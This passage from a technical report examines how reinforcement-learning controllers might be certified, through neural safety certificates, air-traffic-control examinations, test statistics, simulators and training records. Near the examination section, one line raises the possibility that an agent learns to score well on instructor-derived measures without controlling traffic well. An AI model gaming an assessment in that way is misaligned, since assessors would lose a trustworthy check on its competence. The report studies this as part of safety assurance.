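Step 2 changes the controller's weights, so the proof shapes the training. The new loss comes directly from the certificate's conditions and omits the original reward. This helps traceability but makes the study weaker support for certifying a policy that someone else has finished. If the policy were fixed, the developers could adjust only $V$, and after a failed search they would not know whether the policy was unsafe or they had missed a valid certificate.

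### Docking from eleven metres away

The test case is two-dimensional spacecraft docking, the task Hamilton and colleagues used to study dependence on monitors. The state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The craft weighs 12 kilograms, and its thrusters provide up to one newton in each direction. It must reach a square with 0.7-metre sides around the target while obeying the same kind of distance-dependent speed limit.

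Mandal and colleagues first trained controllers of several sizes with ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated each one 4,000 times. The controllers learned to dock easily, but their safety varied erratically with size. Networks with two hidden layers of 8, 16 or 32 neurons docked in every run but were safe in only 11%, 30% and 5% of runs, respectively. The controller with 64 neurons per layer was safe in every run, and the one with 200 was safe in 92% of runs. This supports judging the finished controller, because nobody could have predicted these results from the training set-up.

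The proof required networks small enough to verify, so the controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and the certificate has two of 30. The controller has 562 weights and biases if it outputs only the two thrusts.

They ran five trials for each task, with a limit of 12 hours. The basic method produced a verified certificate only once, for starts within one metre of the target in each direction, and it needed two additions to become practical.

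**Filtering** sets the certificate's value by hand for states where the answer is known in advance. A few lines of code around the network return −10 for goal states and 1.2, which is above $\alpha$, for unsafe states. The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction, so training and verification can both skip it. With filtering, all five trials succeeded for starts within two metres, two of five succeeded within three metres, and none succeeded within four or five metres.

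**Composition** divides the craft's journey into stages. The developers first certify a controller for starts close to the target. They then train a second controller to bring the craft from a larger area to any state that the first certificate covers. A switching rule selects the controller for the current stage and moves to the next one when the craft reaches that stage's goal. There are finitely many stages and each ends after finitely many steps, so the craft reaches the target.

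The table follows the chain of certificates that led to the largest verified area.

| Starts within (each direction) | Certificates in the chain | Trials verified, last stage | Total time, fastest | Total time, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 h | 1.8 h |
| 5 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 h | 3.0 h |
| 7 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.5 h | 2.8 h |
| 9 m | 4 | 5 of 5 | 3.6 h | 4.4 h |
| 11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 h | 7.7 h |

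These times slightly understate how long the method usually takes. Each row adds the time for its last stage to the fastest result for the earlier ones, so even the mean assumes that the earlier stages ran at their fastest. Still, a proof, completed within a day, that covers every start in the area is impressive for a task that earlier methods had failed to verify.

The area is small, though. Hamilton and colleagues started their craft 100 to 150 metres away. If every further stage added two metres and took two hours, reaching 100 metres would take about 45 more stages and 90 hours of computing. That is feasible, but the product would consist of about 50 controllers and a switching rule, and the assessor would have to review all of them.

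### Larger systems since 2024

More recent work handles larger systems, mostly by exploiting special structure or proving less. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, certify platoons of vehicles that follow one another, with controllers first trained by reinforcement learning. Each vehicle gets its own certificate, which depends only on its neighbours. Training and verification took 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, and timed out for 30. Zhou and colleagues therefore reuse the three-vehicle result for platoons of 30 and 300, which adds no computing time.

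The reuse is plausible, since a vehicle in the middle of a long platoon faces much the same situation as one in a short platoon. But the theorem as printed doesn't cover it, because engineers would have to match every vehicle in the new platoon to a different vehicle in the verified one, and the new platoon has 300 vehicles while the verified one has three. Zhou and colleagues presumably intend a looser match, but an assessor would need the corrected theorem and its proof before accepting the result for 300 vehicles.

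For single machines, the test problems remain small. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) includes a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and a two-layer controller with eight neurons per layer. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a drone with twelve state variables that must reach a narrow band of altitude from a small set of starting states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers systems with random disturbances, where a certificate can only guarantee a probability. Its method found certificates for a standard test system in three to five dimensions, where an earlier method had found none. It also produced controllers with a guaranteed 95% probability of reaching the goal safely, for systems with two or three state variables.

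### What the proof leaves open

Verification becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports a much faster verifier that runs on graphics processors, but notes that the computation required still grows rapidly with dimension and can become intractable. Verification is probably far from feasible for now for the delivery vehicle, with its 48 range readings.

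There are two ways around this, and both give up part of the guarantee. The first is to verify during operation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the certificate only around the current state and a limited number of steps ahead. This is much less work than checking every state in advance, but the authority must approve the product before most of the proof exists. The product also needs a backup for when a check fails.

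The second is to sample, as in a test described by Wang and colleagues. Engineers draw random starting states from the region that the certificate marks as safe and simulate the policy from each. About 13,800 runs without a violation would support a violation rate of at most one in a thousand, with a one-in-a-million chance that the sample was misleading. This result is statistical, like other test results, so it no longer rules out the worst case.

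A proof also depends on the model $f$. Orbital motion near a target is unusually well understood, which helps explain why docking is a popular test case. But the conditions guarantee only that $V$ falls by at least $10^{-7}$ per step. If a thruster delivers 0.95 newtons instead of one, the craft arrives in a slightly different state, and $V$ may rise where the proof needed it to fall. Because the margin is so small, an assessor should also check that the verifier's numerical tolerance is smaller. The model also doesn't describe what happens between time steps.

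Zhou and colleagues address this well. They learn a model of the dynamics from data, measure its largest error at points on a grid, and tighten the certificate's conditions to allow for that error and for the motion between time steps. The result then holds for the real system if the model's error between grid points is no larger than at them. That assumption would need to be justified, because a wheel could slip only at a speed that lies between two grid points, where the error isn't measured.

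Finally, the proof covers only what the engineers wrote into the sets. A docking certificate addresses speed and arrival, but it doesn't guarantee that the thrusters won't spray the target with exhaust unless someone listed this as a hazard and described it in terms of the state variables.

### An examination built for people

Air traffic controllers face situations that nobody could list as sets of states, and authorities license them partly by examining them. Project Bluebird applies the same idea to software. NATS, which runs the UK's en route air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter built BluebirdDT for the project. It is a *digital twin* of UK airspace, meaning a simulator that reproduces a particular real system using data from it.

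*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) presents Machine Basic Training, an adaptation of the five-month course that every new NATS trainee takes. Working controllers and instructors helped design it in workshops over a year. The agent's developers can practise on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty. The assessment consists of three more 30-minute exercises, which the developers don't see beforehand, just as human trainees don't.

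Instructors watch each run, grade the agent on a four-point scale for safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and give written reasons. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and rates each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the agent has to be satisfactory in all four. The human course also covers communication and human factors, which the team left out.

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues tested whether instructors could grade agents consistently. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team calls this agreement strong, which seems overstated, but instructors agreed about as well on the agents' runs as on the trainees'.

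Two agents have taken the assessment, and neither was trained by reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews, and Falcon plans routes with an optimisation algorithm. The table shows whether the assessor found each agent satisfactory in each area.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
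| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents failed, and the reason is the best argument for the method. The assessors' comments on safety record no loss of separation for either agent, so both would have passed a test that only counted such losses. But controllers must also *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. If two aircraft are on crossing tracks, a controller might let the lower one climb only to 1,000 feet below the other. An agent that lets it climb further and plans to turn it away later may also keep them apart, but a radio failure before the turn could cause a collision. The assessors noted six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe instruction.

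### The agent that learned by reinforcement

Project Bluebird also has a reinforcement learning agent, which Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*. The agent works in an artificial sector with one or two aircraft. Its policy network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and for the collision-avoidance task it receives ten numbers, including the distance and bearing between the aircraft. Every six seconds it can turn one aircraft left or right by 10 degrees, or do nothing.

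The reward penalises straying from the route, giving instructions too often, and safety problems, with weights of 1, 0.3 and 2 that the team found by trial and error. Its safety term is

$$r_s = \left(\frac{d}{150} - 1\right) e^{-(d_s/5)^2}$$

when the aircraft are less than 150 nautical miles apart, and zero otherwise. Here $d$ is their current distance and $d_s$ is the smallest distance they are predicted to reach on their present courses. The agent therefore loses reward for a dangerous course well before the aircraft are close, which is an attempt to put the idea of ensured separation into a formula.

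After training, a wrapper around the frozen policy merges repeated small turns into one instruction. It holds the traffic still and queries the policy repeatedly, so that seven turns of 10 degrees become "turn right 70 degrees". The agent never trained with this wrapper, so assessors need to examine the policy and wrapper together.

In 100 test episodes with two aircraft, the wrapped policy let them come within 5 nautical miles of each other once. A version trained with 37 possible actions instead of five did so nine times. The wrapped policy averaged 81 instructions per half hour, or about 41 per aircraft, although the team's criterion for success was fewer than 30. These are reasonable research results, but a controller who lost separation once in 100 half-hour sessions with only two aircraft would be removed from the job. The agent also learned turning and climbing as separate tasks, so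 it isn't ready for exercises that combine them.

This agent has no operational approval, and the UK has no established route for granting one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study for people who write assurance arguments, describes a "plausible near-future scenario" in which the agent has completed Machine Basic Training and is entering a supervised trial with live traffic. The case study also notes that the agent is still in simulation research and that only the rules-based and optimisation-based agents have been assessed. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) calls the course exercises a "regulator-certified scenario set", but the certification is for training people.

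### Three exercises and the rest of the sky

Ninety minutes of simulated traffic can only sample a controller's work. Examiners can reasonably assume that a human trainee who does well on three crossing conflicts understands crossing conflicts in general. A neural network may have learned something narrower, and could fail when a fourth conflict involves a faster aircraft. Human trainees also take written and oral exams, spend months supervised by an instructor, and complete further training before they get a licence. UK law regulates this training as well as the examination, so the precedent of human licensing does not support assessing only the finished policy.

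Supporters can reply that examiners can use more than three exercises. BluebirdDT can run faster than real time, and the team plans to release an open sector with automatically generated scenarios. An agent could sit thousands of exercises, and examiners could replay any moment with one aircraft's speed changed. This answers much of the objection about sample size, but expert assessment then becomes the limit, because software can count losses of separation in 10,000 runs while instructors can't write reports on all of them.

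Carvell, Thomas and colleagues hope to turn the instructors' judgements into numerical measures and also use these in reward functions. The examination would then shape training, as the verifier's counterexamples do, but it would lose some of its value as an independent check, because an agent could learn to score well on the measures without controlling traffic well. Something similar may already have happened on a small scale with Hawk, which its developers revised in response to the assessors' comments before the second round. If that round used the same three exercises, they were no longer really hidden.

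### The training evidence each route still needs

If the proof is valid, the authority would not need the reward function, the random seeds or the abandoned attempts. It would still need the hazard analysis behind the unsafe set and evidence that the model $f$ matches the real machine. Much of that evidence may come from the data that developers used to build or check the training simulator. The authority would also need proof that the product uses the verified weights, since the verifier has to check any rounded version again.

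The examination depends more heavily on the training record, because the assessor has to know that the agent never practised on the hidden exercises, how many earlier versions took them, and how closely the simulator matches real traffic. For the three assessment exercises, the team replayed trainees' instructions in BluebirdDT and found that 92% to 100% of aircraft stayed within half the required separation distance of their original paths. A real sector would need a similar comparison with radar data.

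The training record can also help examiners decide what to test. The case study on explainability calls for developers to document which sectors, traffic conditions and periods the training simulations covered, and why they chose the reward weights. If an agent trained only on Boeing 757s at a single altitude, as Bluebird's did for its turning tasks, examiners should first test it with a slow turboprop climbing through the traffic.

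## Does compliance in training carry over to operation?

A delivery vehicle that stays within its collision limit during training has done so only in a simulator. Shields and certificates also hold only for the engineers' model of the environment. The certification authority has to decide whether to approve operation in a real warehouse or airspace, so the developer needs a reason to believe that the result carries over.

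It is difficult to show that compliance in training carries over to operation. The failures that matter most in aviation are too rare to observe in any practical number of real tests. Simulation allows many more tests, but the simulator may not match real conditions.

### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of its missions and the missions are independent. The chance of completing $n$ missions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

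$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ failure-free missions, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Claiming a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 missions. If one mission fails, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and the same claim takes about 4,700 missions.

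The formula also works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. Demonstrating that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to accumulate them.

The missions also have to be independent. If 3,000 simulated missions use random layouts but the same floor friction, they count as 3,000 trials of the layout but only one of the friction.

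Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the example of a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. If one copy were tested, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years. They looked for ways to avoid such long tests and found none.

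They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they fix. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Extrapolation is even harder to defend for a neural network, because retraining can change the policy's behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure.

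### Ways around the arithmetic

One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. An engineer may have evidence from similar products, and a Bayesian calculation can include it. Suppose this prior evidence is worth $h_0$ hours of failure-free operation. After $h$ further hours without a failure, the 95% limit on the hourly failure rate is

$$\frac{3}{h_0 + h}$$

To claim one in a billion after 10,000 hours of tests, the engineer would need prior evidence equivalent to nearly three billion hours of testing, so the tests themselves would contribute almost nothing. With no prior evidence, the same calculation gives a system that has run for $h$ hours without failing only an even chance of running for another $h$. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. *Software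 Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 makes a similar concession.

*Importance sampling* makes better use of each test. The developer draws conditions $x$ from a distribution $q$ in which dangerous ones are common, and then corrects for how often they occur in service, $p(x)$:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{failure}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

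Suppose a severe gust occurs in one mission in 10,000. If a drone survives 3,000 test missions that all include such a gust, its failure rate in gusts is probably below one in 1,000, so gusts probably cause a failure in at most one mission in 10 million. Ordinary tests would have needed 30 million missions to support the same conclusion. But that conclusion depends on the one-in-10,000 figure, which has to come from weather records, and it covers only the hazard the developer thought to sample.

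*Adaptive stress testing* uses a second learning agent to search for failures. The agent controls disturbances, such as wind and sensor noise, and earns reward for making the policy fail under likely ones. It can find failures in hours that random tests might miss for years. If it finds none, though, the developer has no failure rate to report, because the search may have been poor.

In practice, aviation relies most on architecture, and most of the safety claim depends on a run-time monitor. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by a group that included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, concludes that such monitors could keep systems adequately safe if they detect and stop out-of-bounds behaviour quickly enough. The applicant can develop the monitor under DO-178C, which doesn't require a measured failure rate for software.

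An applicant takes a risk by multiplying the failure rates of a program and its backup, because this assumes that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli warn that the two may fail at the same moments. They cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if the true joint rate is a thousand times higher, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure.

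A policy and its monitor may share an airspeed sensor or a wrong assumption about the aircraft. An agent that trained with the monitor may also depend on it, as the docking experiments showed. The applicant therefore has to argue from the design that the policy and monitor are independent.

### What simulated hours are worth

Butler and Finelli doubted that faster tests would help, because engineers often take longer to check a program's answer than the program takes to produce it. This objection has weakened for simulated vehicles, since software can immediately detect a crash.

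Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI*, reports an estimate by the German defence company Helsing that its air combat agent, Centaur, gathered the equivalent of 50 pilot-years in a few hours. Fifty years of continuous flight is about 438,000 hours. If "a few hours" means four, the same computers could simulate three billion hours in about three years. (Centaur's own 50 years don't count as a test, because its weights kept changing.)

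A developer could therefore get the required number of simulated hours, but they would describe the simulator. Let $p_{\text{sim}}$ be the failure rate in simulation, and let $\delta$ be the chance that a real mission fails although its simulated counterpart succeeds. Every real failure either has a matching simulated failure or doesn't, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \delta$$

More simulation reduces only the uncertainty about $p_{\text{sim}}$. To bound $\delta$, the developer has to run the same missions in simulation and in reality. By the formula for clean records, 300 matched missions without such a mismatch bound $\delta$ at 1%. On this evidence, the developer can't claim a real failure rate below 1%, even after a billion simulated hours.

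Engineers learn more from comparing the simulator's predicted measurements with those from real flights than from comparing only whether each flight succeeded. If the simulator predicts that two aircraft will pass 2,000 feet apart and they pass at 1,950, the engineers learn something about the simulator's error without a collision. After 300 such comparisons, they would know the typical error well. But a claim that the probability of failure is one in a billion would still depend on the size of the rarest errors, which 300 flights are too few to reveal.

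Simulation is much better at showing that a policy is unsafe, as the targeted trials of the York vehicle did without a real warehouse.

### Training for a simulator that is wrong

Developers can prepare a policy for the simulator's errors through *domain randomisation*. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws its physical settings $\xi$ from a distribution $\mu$. For the delivery vehicle these could be floor friction, cargo weight, sensor noise and motor delay. Training then looks for the policy with the best average return:

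$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

Engineers randomise the simulator's settings in the hope that the real warehouse will resemble one more variation. This is sensible, but training optimises average performance, so a policy can score well and still fail under rare combinations of settings. If the simulator varies ten settings independently, all ten will fall in the worst tenth of their ranges once in ten billion episodes on average. Randomisation also covers only the settings that the engineers thought to vary. Widening the ranges can worsen performance in ordinary conditions, since a policy that must work on ice may drive slowly everywhere.

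An assessor can compare the training ranges with the conditions where the vehicle will operate. If training covered friction from 0.4 to 0.8 and the warehouse floor measures 0.35 when wet, the assessor knows about the gap before the vehicle has moved. The assessor couldn't see this gap in the final weights, and testers would find it only if they thought to try a wet floor.

Another approach is to make the simulator more accurate. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a model of the X-62A, the US Air Force's experimental modified F-16. Engineers built the model by fitting simple equations, including time delays, to flight-test data at many flight conditions and joining them together. The study used this model to test a controller trained by reinforcement learning, together with a run-time monitor that engineers had designed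 on a simpler model. This simulated test is a good way to check, before a flight, whether the monitor still works when the dynamics change.

Authorities have not yet settled what evidence is needed to show that compliance in training carries over to operation. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for evidence of how a model performs under unfamiliar inputs and disturbances. But the report covers supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning.

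### A guaranteed limit meets a real F-16

In September 2024, a team flew a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A, with a human pilot in place of a learned agent. As Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain, it constantly predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would keep the aircraft within its limits. The command sent to the aircraft is

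$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

where $h$ is the remaining safety margin and $\beta$ sets how late the monitor steps in. Far from the limit, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot has control. At the limit, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup takes over completely.

The proof that this works uses a model that treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and assumes the nose always points exactly along the flight path. The flights tested how much these simplifications matter. In one test, the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them.

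Another test limited the load factor, the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity ($g$). Guardrails restricted the commanded load to between 0.2 and 4 $g$. In the model, the actual load approaches the command gradually and cannot overshoot, so restricting the command is enough to keep the load within the limits. In flight, however, the measured load went past the limits by fractions of a $g$.

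Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the delay between command and response. But their model already includes a simple delay of this kind and predicts no overshoot, so either the real aircraft has some behaviour that the model lacks or the sensors were at fault. The model's exact guarantee therefore held only approximately in flight. The overshoot was harmless, and engineers could easily correct for it by setting the software limit slightly below the true one, but they would need flight data to choose the margin.

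The team reports success on all 14 test points, flown over five flights. With so few tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. But the pilot was trying to break the limits, which made each test more demanding than a routine flight, so the record is better than that figure suggests.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

In December 2022, agents trained by machine learning and supplied by four organisations flew the X-62A in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving figures.

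By September 2023 the agents were flying mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to head-on attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent but never had to during the dogfights.

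The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights should not be treated as 21 clean trials of one policy. Aerospace America reports that the teams often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air, and that DARPA swapped in different versions of the agents. Kohler also gives no count of how often the automatic protections activated, which is separate from a pilot pressing the switch.

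Those protections allowed the flights to go ahead. According to The Air Current, the X-62A's system of "safety trips" dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. The Test Pilot School left this system unchanged when it installed the agents. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* also describes the unmodified safety systems as the ultimate protection.

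Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe a similar arrangement in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, a hazard analysis from the Air Force Research Laboratory. In their hypothetical test, an agent trained by reinforcement learning joins another aircraft in formation. The test relies on a safety pilot, a flight envelope smaller than the aircraft's own, automatic trips and a run-time monitor. The lead aircraft can at first be a simulation that sends signals to the real aircraft, so an early mistake can't cause a collision.

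The school probably gave little or no safety credit for how the agents had been trained. If the clearance had depended on the training history of particular weights, the teams could hardly have replaced those weights overnight. This conclusion is an inference from public statements, and the clearance documents might contain more detail.

Simulator results did help decide which agents were ready to fly. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the suppliers, describes tests in simulation, then with real aircraft hardware on the ground, and then in supervised flight. An agent had to win more than 90% of its offensive matches and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones. It was also supposed to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, with almost no violations. These requirements apply to the finished agent's behaviour, not to its training.

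Shield AI says that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". In early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to distance, the engineers added this constraint to training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvement. The simulator's physics may not have been the cause, because an agent could fly the same way in a perfect simulator if its training didn't account for what pilots consider dangerous. Flight tests can therefore expose missing requirements as well as simulator errors.

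The flights also left out many combat conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they lacked real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since addressed part of this gap with 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights using live infrared data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*.

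### The Gripen E flights

Helsing's Centaur agent flew in a Swedish Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Helsing had trained it by self-play, in which an agent learns by competing against copies of itself. In the tests, it manoeuvred for long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire. Helsing (2025) says a safety pilot could take back control at any time.

Unlike the X-62A, this was a standard aircraft, and it flew outside military test ranges. Felstead attributes this to its design, which keeps rapid software updates completely separate from the flight control system. The agent can request a turn, but separate software moves the control surfaces. This separation is another example of architectural credit, and it helps explain how the aircraft could take off eight weeks after the main integration work began.

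Separation keeps a bad agent from corrupting the flight controls, but the agent can still request a flyable turn towards another aircraft, so the pilot is still needed. Neither Helsing nor Felstead describes the evidence behind the flight clearance or says whether Centaur's training contributed to it.

The accounts also differ on what happened. According to Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'*, the first two flights took place "via a simulator", and in the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. Helsing says that Centaur had full control of the aircraft. The mention of a simulator may refer to simulated opponents, but the difference over the pilot's role is important. If a pilot carried out each command, the pilot could decline a bad one before it took effect, and the flights would be weaker evidence of how the agent behaves alone.

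### Telling the two views apart

Authorities let the agents fly because pilots and conventional systems could contain them, so the flights don't support either view of certification. Containment is a sound basis for an experiment, but a drone delivering packages in a forest has no pilot on board and doesn't have 10,000 feet of altitude in which to recover.

Shield AI's experience offers some support to both sides. The aggressive approach became apparent when pilots flew with the agent, which supports those who would judge the finished policy. The engineers then fixed it by changing the training, and the fix apparently carried over to the next flights. This shows that training affects behaviour in the air, which nobody disputes, but not that an assessor could have predicted the problem from a training record.

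The two views make different predictions about policies that score equally in the same simulator tests. If the training process matters to an assessor, policies whose developers randomised the simulator over measured ranges should lose less performance in flight, and the training records should help predict which policies those are. On the rival view, a sufficiently varied set of tests already contains this information, so knowing the training history shouldn't improve the prediction.

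DARPA may already have suitable data, since several versions of agents from four organisations flew the same aircraft. According to Aerospace America, DARPA has not released even the results of the dogfights.

A new trial could settle more if, before each flight, the developers filed the simulator's predictions with the authority, such as the closest approach, the peak load and the number of monitor interventions, each with a 90% interval. If the simulator is as good as the developers claim, about 45 of 50 measured closest approaches should fall inside their intervals, and there would be only about a 2.5% chance of ten or more misses. That many misses would therefore give the authority good reason to distrust the simulator.

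The advance commitment matters because developers could otherwise adjust friction or delay after a flight until the simulator reproduces it. Passing would justify some trust in the simulator under the conditions flown, and the authority could limit the first approval to those conditions.

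## Can a training record explain what the agent learned?

An authority can use predictions filed before a flight to test the simulator, but not to learn why the policy behaves as it does. Supporters of process-based certification expect the training record to help with that. An assessor could use a record to repeat the training run, audit the developers' decisions, or explain the policy's behaviour. Records work well for auditing but much less well for explaining behaviour.

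The table lists what a complete record would contain, building on the AMLAS-RL development log and the AI Act's documentation requirements. *Hyperparameters* are settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate, unlike the weights, which training adjusts.

| Item | What to record | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Code and simulator | Exact versions, including the learning library | Repeating |
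| Hardware | Chip types, number of parallel simulations, every interruption and restart | Repeating |
| Random seeds | All seeds, including those of abandoned runs | Repeating, auditing |
| Hyperparameters | Final values and every value tried | Repeating, auditing |
| Reward revisions | Each version and the behaviour that prompted the change | Auditing, explaining |
| Checkpoints | Weights saved at intervals, with measurements that are not part of the reward | Explaining |
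| Rejected candidates | How many there were, their scores and the tests they took | Auditing |
| Stopping decision | The rule set in advance, and any departure from it | Auditing |

### Repeating the run

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. In reinforcement learning, it affects the network's starting weights and the agent's experience, so small early differences can grow throughout training.

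Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed so much that, by a statistical test, they appeared to come from different methods. The test would mean little if the researchers chose the groups after seeing the results, since ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. But two laboratories with five seeds each could still have obtained those two curves. The code also mattered, as three implementations of the same algorithm, with the same size of network, earned average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on that robot.

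Results still vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs with the standard algorithm PPO failed. At that rate, a team that trains five agents has a 17% chance of seeing no failures, and it would need to train nine for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

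They also measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the possible range of scores. Late in training, on 21 tasks that all four algorithms could learn to some extent, the gap averaged 33% for PPO and 11% for TD-MPC, the most consistent algorithm. In their supervised learning experiments, the gap never exceeded 5%. This difference is a good reason to ask for more evidence about variation between runs than EASA's guidance for supervised learning requires.

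Fixing the seed removes this variation only if the computer also does its arithmetic in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. If results are rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts that they calculate in parallel, and different chips may combine the parts in different orders.

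A training run can be repeated exactly in a controlled set-up. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover, with the simulator and the agent running in step on fixed hardware. Five runs with the same seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint, while the final returns of five runs with different seeds varied by about 7%. Training is often less repeatable in fast simulators that run thousands of copies of a task on a GPU. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) warns that training in one of them, Isaac Gym, may not be repeatable even with a fixed seed. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rolled a simulated ball into a stack of 27 cubes and found that some simulators gave different results when started from identical conditions.

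The record also has to include accidents. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) describes a robot-learning project in which one training run moved to a different type of GPU and back, and two others each ran for about two days as duplicate processes from one checkpoint. Nobody could reproduce the duplicated runs exactly from their seeds. Hardware can also affect a model after training. When the project's team ran the same model on two types of GPU, the model assigned 2.5% to 8% of robot images to different categories. A frozen policy is repeatable on one machine, but the assessor should therefore test it on the hardware that the product will use.

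Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *OPEN-1B* how their company, Gensyn, trained a language model so that anyone can replay any training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers. The company published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a digital fingerprint of each step. Training this way took about five times as much computing as a standard set-up. This was ordinary language-model training on fixed text, so a reinforcement learning project would also need to make its simulator repeatable.

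Replaying a run can show that the developers trained the policy as they said they did, with no hidden data. But the replay also reproduces the policy's faults, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases. A looser standard from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is probably more useful for most certification projects. It requires that others can trace the experiment, that the developers measure the variation between runs, and that the conclusions do not depend on one hidden seed.

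### The same score with different behaviour

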